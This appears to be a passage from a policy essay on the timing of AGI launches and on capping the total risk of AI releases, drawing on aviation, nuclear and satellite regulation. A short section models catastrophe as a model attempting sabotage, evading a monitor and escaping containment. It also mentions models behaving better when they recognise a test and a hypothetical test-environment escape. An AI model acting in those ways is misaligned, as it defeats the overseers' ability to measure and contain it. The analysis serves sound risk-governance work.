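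Bostrom argues for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and launching it now would carry a 20% risk. If the developers could choose any pace, it would be best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. If launching now carried an 80% risk, it would be best to launch 2.2 years after AGI would otherwise have arrived.

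Testing during the pause can shorten it. In a version of the model where the developer doesn't know the launch risk but can learn something about it from tests, testing makes the average launch later in some scenarios and earlier in others. In one scenario, it shortens the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People now alive still benefit overall, because a system that repeatedly passes its tests can launch sooner. Better information, like a better safety technique, can therefore lead to a slightly riskier launch even when everyone uses it sensibly.

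In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan extends Binder's comparison to a danger that comes in many steps instead of one launch, and reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. A month's pause lowers total risk if the safety knowledge gained in that month, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard from the existing model during the pause. In a scenario of 18 months of rapid progress, a month's pause at the start reduces the area under the hazard curve by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as models become more capable. After about month 16 a pause increases the risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

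Starting a 12-month pause immediately and moving computing power from capability research to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better in this scenario. Gan then tests two reasons for waiting. Safety research might be three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early might stop being useful as models change. Either alone barely changes the result. With both, starting a little after month nine is best and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting immediately.

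Pausing somewhat too early therefore has little downside here, while pausing too late can do harm. Bostrom's advice relies on a much larger burst of progress at the end, and on developers being willing to stop then. He also lists several ways a pause could backfire. For example, a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a pause that exempted national security might move the work to the military.

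### Criticism of Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the tendency towards acceleration in Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about the very long-term future. The paper states this restriction openly, but Häggström compares that statement to a deniability clause, which lets Bostrom say he is only exploring one view while readers come away thinking that an early launch is a good idea.

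Häggström also thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The paper does not discuss consent either. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but argues that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

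Commenters on Bostrom's forum post raised similar points. Jan Kulveit wrote that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view and is worth working out separately. He wrote that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that wanting the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He responded to the point about the patient's wishes by saying that one can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide.

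Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care mostly about their current citizens. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people now alive, and often leave debts to later generations. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive dies happy.

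That reply seems right, and it makes a large difference to the choice between launching after 9.4 years and after 37.7. The longer wait shortens the expected lifespan of each person now alive by 345 years but raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. For someone who cares about both, even moderate concern for future generations could justify waiting much longer than 9.4 years, though not necessarily the full 37.7, since the last few years of waiting achieve very little.

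### Which estimates favour waiting

Binder's rule also implies that waiting lowers the total risk if the rate of safety progress, λ, is greater than *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The table converts this threshold into the yearly fall in launch risk that research has to achieve.

| Launch risk now | Background hazard 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.4% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 24% |
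| 25% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If launching now carries a 10% risk and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting is better even if research removes only a hundredth of the launch risk each year. Launching immediately is better only if the launch risk is low, the background hazard is high, or safety research is making almost no progress. Someone who thinks a launch today carries a 25% risk, as some forecasters do, would have to believe that the background hazard is several percent a year, or that safety research has nearly stalled, to favor launching now.

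The hazard could be that high, since the Stern Review's figure predates today's AI and systems already in use may have raised the risk. But *r* includes only hazards that a successful launch would remove, and some would probably remain. The death rate of 2.5% a year belongs in the calculation only if the goal is to extend the lives of people now alive.

There is no good measurement of λ. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% over a year. At that rate, waiting would lower total risk in every case in the table except a 1% launch risk with a 3% background hazard. But Gan derived the rate from a forecasting group's judgement about how much a safety regime would help, so it is not independent evidence of fast safety progress.

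For a single developer, waiting also adds risk if a less careful rival might launch first. Suppose the developer's launch risk is 10% and waiting a year would lower it by about one percentage point. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival launches at a 25% risk, the chance of a rival launching first adds three points, so launching now is safer. If the rival's risk were 12%, that chance would add only 0.4 points, and waiting would be safer. A developer that overestimates how careless its rivals are will therefore launch too early, and if several developers make this mistake, each may launch at a risk they would all have preferred to reduce first.

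## How a limit on total risk could work

Developers that pressure one another to launch early might all accept a shared limit on total risk, since each would have to slow down only if the others did too. Other industries have already dealt with part of this problem. Their regulators limited the risk of each flight, reactor or spacecraft, and then the number of flights, reactors and spacecraft grew.

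### Airliners

In the mid-1990s, US commercial flights had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate had dropped sharply between 1950 and 1970 but hardly changed over the next two decades, while traffic kept growing. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015, even though flying would be no more dangerous per flight than before. The commission recommended cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

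GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), from the audit office of the US Congress, made a similar projection for the United States. Commercial aviation averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96. If flight hours grew as forecast and the accident rate stayed the same, there would be nine a year by 2007. Keeping the number at six would require cutting the rate by a third, and meeting the commission's goal would reduce the number to about two.

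The rate fell by 65% to 83%, depending on the measure. AeroSafety World (2007) put the drop in the risk of fatal accidents at 73%, and Purser (2007), in *The two worlds of aviation*, reported a 65% drop in the three-year average rate of fatal crashes. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. Even a 65% drop would reduce nine projected accidents to about three. Nobody had to limit the number of flights, because the rate fell much faster than traffic grew.

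For general aviation, which includes private flying, officials set a limit on the number of fatal accidents instead. They aimed for no more than 350 in 2007, a year for which GAO projected 484 if the accident rate stayed the same. But their interim goal was 379 a year for three years, which was higher than the 354 in 1999. A limit on the total achieves little if officials set it above the current total.

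### Reactors

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) started from an acceptable number of accidents and worked back to the risk per reactor. It considered an almost threefold expansion of the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, which would mean about 40,000 reactor-years of operation between 2005 and 2055. Engineers had estimated the risk of core damage in US plants at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which implies four such accidents over that period. MIT wanted at most one, and recommended making reactors ten times safer, which would reduce the expected number to 0.4.

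The accident rate at US plants had been higher than the engineers estimated, with one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 2,679 reactor-years. At that rate, the expansion would bring about 15 accidents. One accident is weak evidence, since the chance of at least one was almost one in four even if the engineers were right. MIT still advised keeping the historical record in mind because the engineers' method left a lot of uncertainty.

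The expansion hasn't happened, and world nuclear capacity has grown only slightly since 2003. But in 2011 a single earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima, nearly as many as MIT had projected over fifty years for a much larger fleet. Multiplying the risk per reactor by the number of reactors gives the right average number of accidents but doesn't show that several reactors can fail together.

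### Satellites

*Safety criteria*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 for each rocket launch, with the same limit for each re-entry. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires a casualty risk below 1 in 10,000 for each satellite that falls back to Earth at the end of its life. If 6,000 satellites came down in a year, all just within that limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6.

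The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) projects the same total for 2035, compared with 0.07 in 2021. The projection assumes that companies complete 12 large constellations and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survives re-entry. SpaceX says its satellites burn up completely and asked the FAA to correct the report, according to *SpaceX counters FAA claims*. The FAA accepts that the increase would be minimal if SpaceX is right, since Starlink accounts for over 85% of the projected risk.

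The FAA points out that the FCC's approach "does not account for cumulative risk". Test ranges have yearly limits that could serve as a guide, but Ailor (2020) noted that nobody had discussed such limits for re-entering constellations. When the FCC asked for comments, companies with large constellations preferred a limit per spacecraft, while others preferred a cumulative one. As of September 2023, the FCC had no cumulative limit.

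### How small the allowance would be

Suppose a government wanted to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe from new releases below 1%. The table divides this 1% equally among different numbers of releases. The last column shows how many independent trials without a catastrophe would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a release's risk is within its share.

| Releases | Allowance per release | Trials without failure |
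|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 40 | 0.025% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

For 20 releases, each could carry a risk of about 0.05%, a tenth of what the developer in the earlier examples accepted. No developer can run trials to confirm a risk this low, because a single failure would be a catastrophe. Waiting for a record of safe releases wouldn't work either, since it would take 6,000 releases, or 600 years at ten a year.

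The number of releases is also unknown in advance. One way to handle this is to let developers use a tenth of the remaining total each year. With a limit of 1%, they could run a risk of 0.1% in the first year, 0.09% in the second, and so on. After ten years they would have used about 65% of the total, and they could never exceed it however long the danger lasted. But to keep up a constant pace of releases, they would have to reduce the risk of each release by 10% a year.

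### What a safety argument can supply

A developer can test the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, even though it can't test for the catastrophe directly. Suppose a model could cause a catastrophe only if it attempted sabotage, a monitor missed the attempt, and containment then failed. If the chances of these three steps are at most 5%, 10% and 10%, the overall risk is at most 0.05%. Testers could establish each limit with 95% confidence in 59, 29 and 29 trials without a failure. That is 117 trials in total, compared with about 6,000 to establish the 0.05% limit without separating the steps. However, the confidence that all three limits hold would be about 86%.

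MIT used the same reasoning for reactors. Containment would fail in about one in ten core-damage accidents, so reducing core damage to once per 100,000 reactor-years would reduce large releases of radioactivity to about once per million reactor-years.

The calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that one weakness defeats both the monitor and the containment, the risk in the AI example doubles to about 0.1%. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could also make the first figure look much lower than it is.

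Launch operators must provide a structured argument of this kind. Under the federal rules, they must identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards, including software faults, human error and interactions between components, and verify that their safeguards work. After a flight, they must resolve any inconsistency between their analysis and the flight data before the vehicle flies again. AI developers could adopt this last rule quite easily. If a model escaped its test environment, the developer could not make its next release until it had explained why its safety argument had not anticipated the escape.

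*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) ties risk limits to things that testers can measure. In its hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark must have a specified level of security, intended to keep the risk of major economic damage below 1% a year. The developer can check the score and the security, but relies on expert judgement that this level of security is enough for a model with that score. According to the framework, as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a process that could provide high assurance of safety for large language models.

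The argument may also be wrong. If there is a 0.5% chance that it misses a flaw, and that flaw makes the real risk 10%, this alone uses up the whole 0.05% allowance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins to allow for such uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often leave these margins out.

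A regulator could also use a range instead of one exact number. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A similar range for AI would make sense, because nobody can tell a 0.04% risk from a 0.06% one. A safety argument can't prove that a release is within its allowance, but a regulator can check its specific claims and would have good grounds for refusing the release if one of them fails.

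### Dividing the total among developers

If five developers make 20 releases each, a 1% limit on total risk leaves only 0.01% per release. The FAA considered how to divide a yearly limit on total risk among satellite companies. One option was first come, first served, which for AI would reward the developers that moved fastest. Another was equal shares, which are simple but would give a company a reason to split into several. Companies that never built a dangerous model would also get shares they didn't need.

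A regulator could instead auction the shares, as some governments do with pollution permits. The total risk allowed would stay the same whoever bought them, and a safer developer could make more releases with the same share. Rich companies might buy most of the shares, so the regulator would probably have to limit how much any one company could hold.

Foreign developers are a harder problem because a national limit on AI would not bind them, just as the FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad. The regulator could set aside part of the total for them, but if their risk exceeded that part, even a complete halt at home might not bring the total back within the limit. Solving this would require an international agreement.

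Every developer would also have to measure risk in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company it assessed expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability, so there are no company figures to add up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common method for measuring misuse risk. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the expected number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then adds up the results, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights can count as more.

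Unlike an approval at launch, this captures growth in use. But the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other parameters as illustrative. They found too little evidence to produce a usable number for biological weapons.

Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Auctions would strengthen that incentive, because a lower estimate would save the developer money. Independent assessors should therefore make the estimates, and neither the developer nor its competitors should choose the assessors.

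### What uses up the allowance

Changing what a limit covers can change how much risk it permits. In 2016 the FAA set separate risk limits for launch and re-entry. A vehicle that does both can now have a total of up to 2 expected casualties per 10,000 missions without breaking either limit.

Under a limit on total risk, a developer gains nothing by splitting one release into two, because both draw on the same allowance. It could still gain by leaving things out of the count, such as updates to existing models or models that only its own staff use. The regulator could prevent this by deducting from the allowance for every significant advance, released or not, and for every month that each model remains in use.

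*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that could help with the second charge. It borrows the idea from banking rules, which give assets weights according to their risk. The score for a model is:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Autonomy depends on how freely the model can act, and reach depends on how many users and other systems it could affect. A coordinator would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, so a model that spread to twice as many users would score about twice as high. Very capable models would always have some minimum reach, even in a sealed test environment.

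Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. If every model doubled its reach, all the reach scores would stay the same even though total exposure had doubled, so a limit on total risk would need a fixed scale. The score also isn't a probability, so the regulator would still have to judge how much risk a given score represents.

Counting the same amount of risk for every release would encourage developers to make fewer, larger advances. Suppose an ordinary advance carries a 0.05% risk, and the risk grows with the square of the advance's size. A developer that makes ten double-sized advances instead of twenty ordinary ones runs a 0.2% risk each time, or about 2% in total. If the regulator counted 0.05% per release, it would record a total of only 0.5%.

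The charge should therefore increase with the size of the advance, and faster than the size if the risk does. Since nobody knows exactly how risk grows with size, the regulator could also forbid very large advances. Developers could then still learn from small steps, as long as they had to finish studying each one before taking the next.

*CENTRY* (2026) suggests monitoring how much of a risk budget is in use at any moment, with separate amounts for a system's data, hardware and models. It would allow one part to exceed its share if another is using less than its own. It would also reserve some of the budget because the risks of the parts may not add up to the risk of the whole. A regulator would need a similar reserve for the risks that arise when different companies' models interact.

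### Risks that delay would add

A limit that counts only the risk of releases ignores the risk of waiting. Suppose a developer could make 20 releases in five years at 0.5% risk each, or take 15 years and keep the total risk of its releases to 1%. The table adds the state risk that would last until the developer finished.

| State risk per year | Total over 5 years without the limit | Total over 15 years with the limit |
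|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| 3% | 22.1% | 36.9% |

The limit lowers total risk only if state risk is below about 0.9% a year. At 3% a year, the limit raises total risk by almost 15 percentage points, even though the developer complies perfectly.

One answer is to include state risk in the total and allow a riskier release when it would remove more risk than it adds. Every developer would have an incentive to claim that its next model met this condition, so the regulator should make the estimate itself and require evidence that the model would reduce the danger. If state risk alone exceeds the limit, nobody can comply, and the regulator would do better to aim for the lowest total it can achieve.

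### Proposals to limit the pace

The US proposal closest to such a limit is the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. As of December 4, 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A November 2026 press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, appears to announce the same proposal.

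Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the developer in the earlier examples would make six releases with a 0.5% risk each, or about 3% in total. That is three times the 1% that a strict limit might allow for the whole dangerous period.

Transformer describes two other major proposals, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of development and deployment, but the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would let the government block dangerous models, deciding on one model at a time. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was weaker still and could make it legally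 harder to stop a dangerous release.

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have proposed that companies agree on capability limits among themselves. Such an agreement could start sooner than a law but would be easier to abandon. However, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should go through democratic processes.

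Any limit on pace needs a way to measure progress. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose choosing a measure of progress, establishing its past trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. This is difficult. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, so evaluators might not be able to tell whether Anthropic was breaking a law that prohibited anything above twice the earlier pace.

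A limit on pace works better with a limit on the risk per release, since a developer could otherwise take less care with each release. In the example of twenty releases, holding the developer to four ordinary-sized releases a year at 0.25% each would preserve the whole safety gain over five years, and the regulator would never have to estimate the total risk. But if the danger lasted ten years, the same two limits would allow a total risk of 9.5% instead of 4.9%, so the regulator would have to tighten at least one of them over time.
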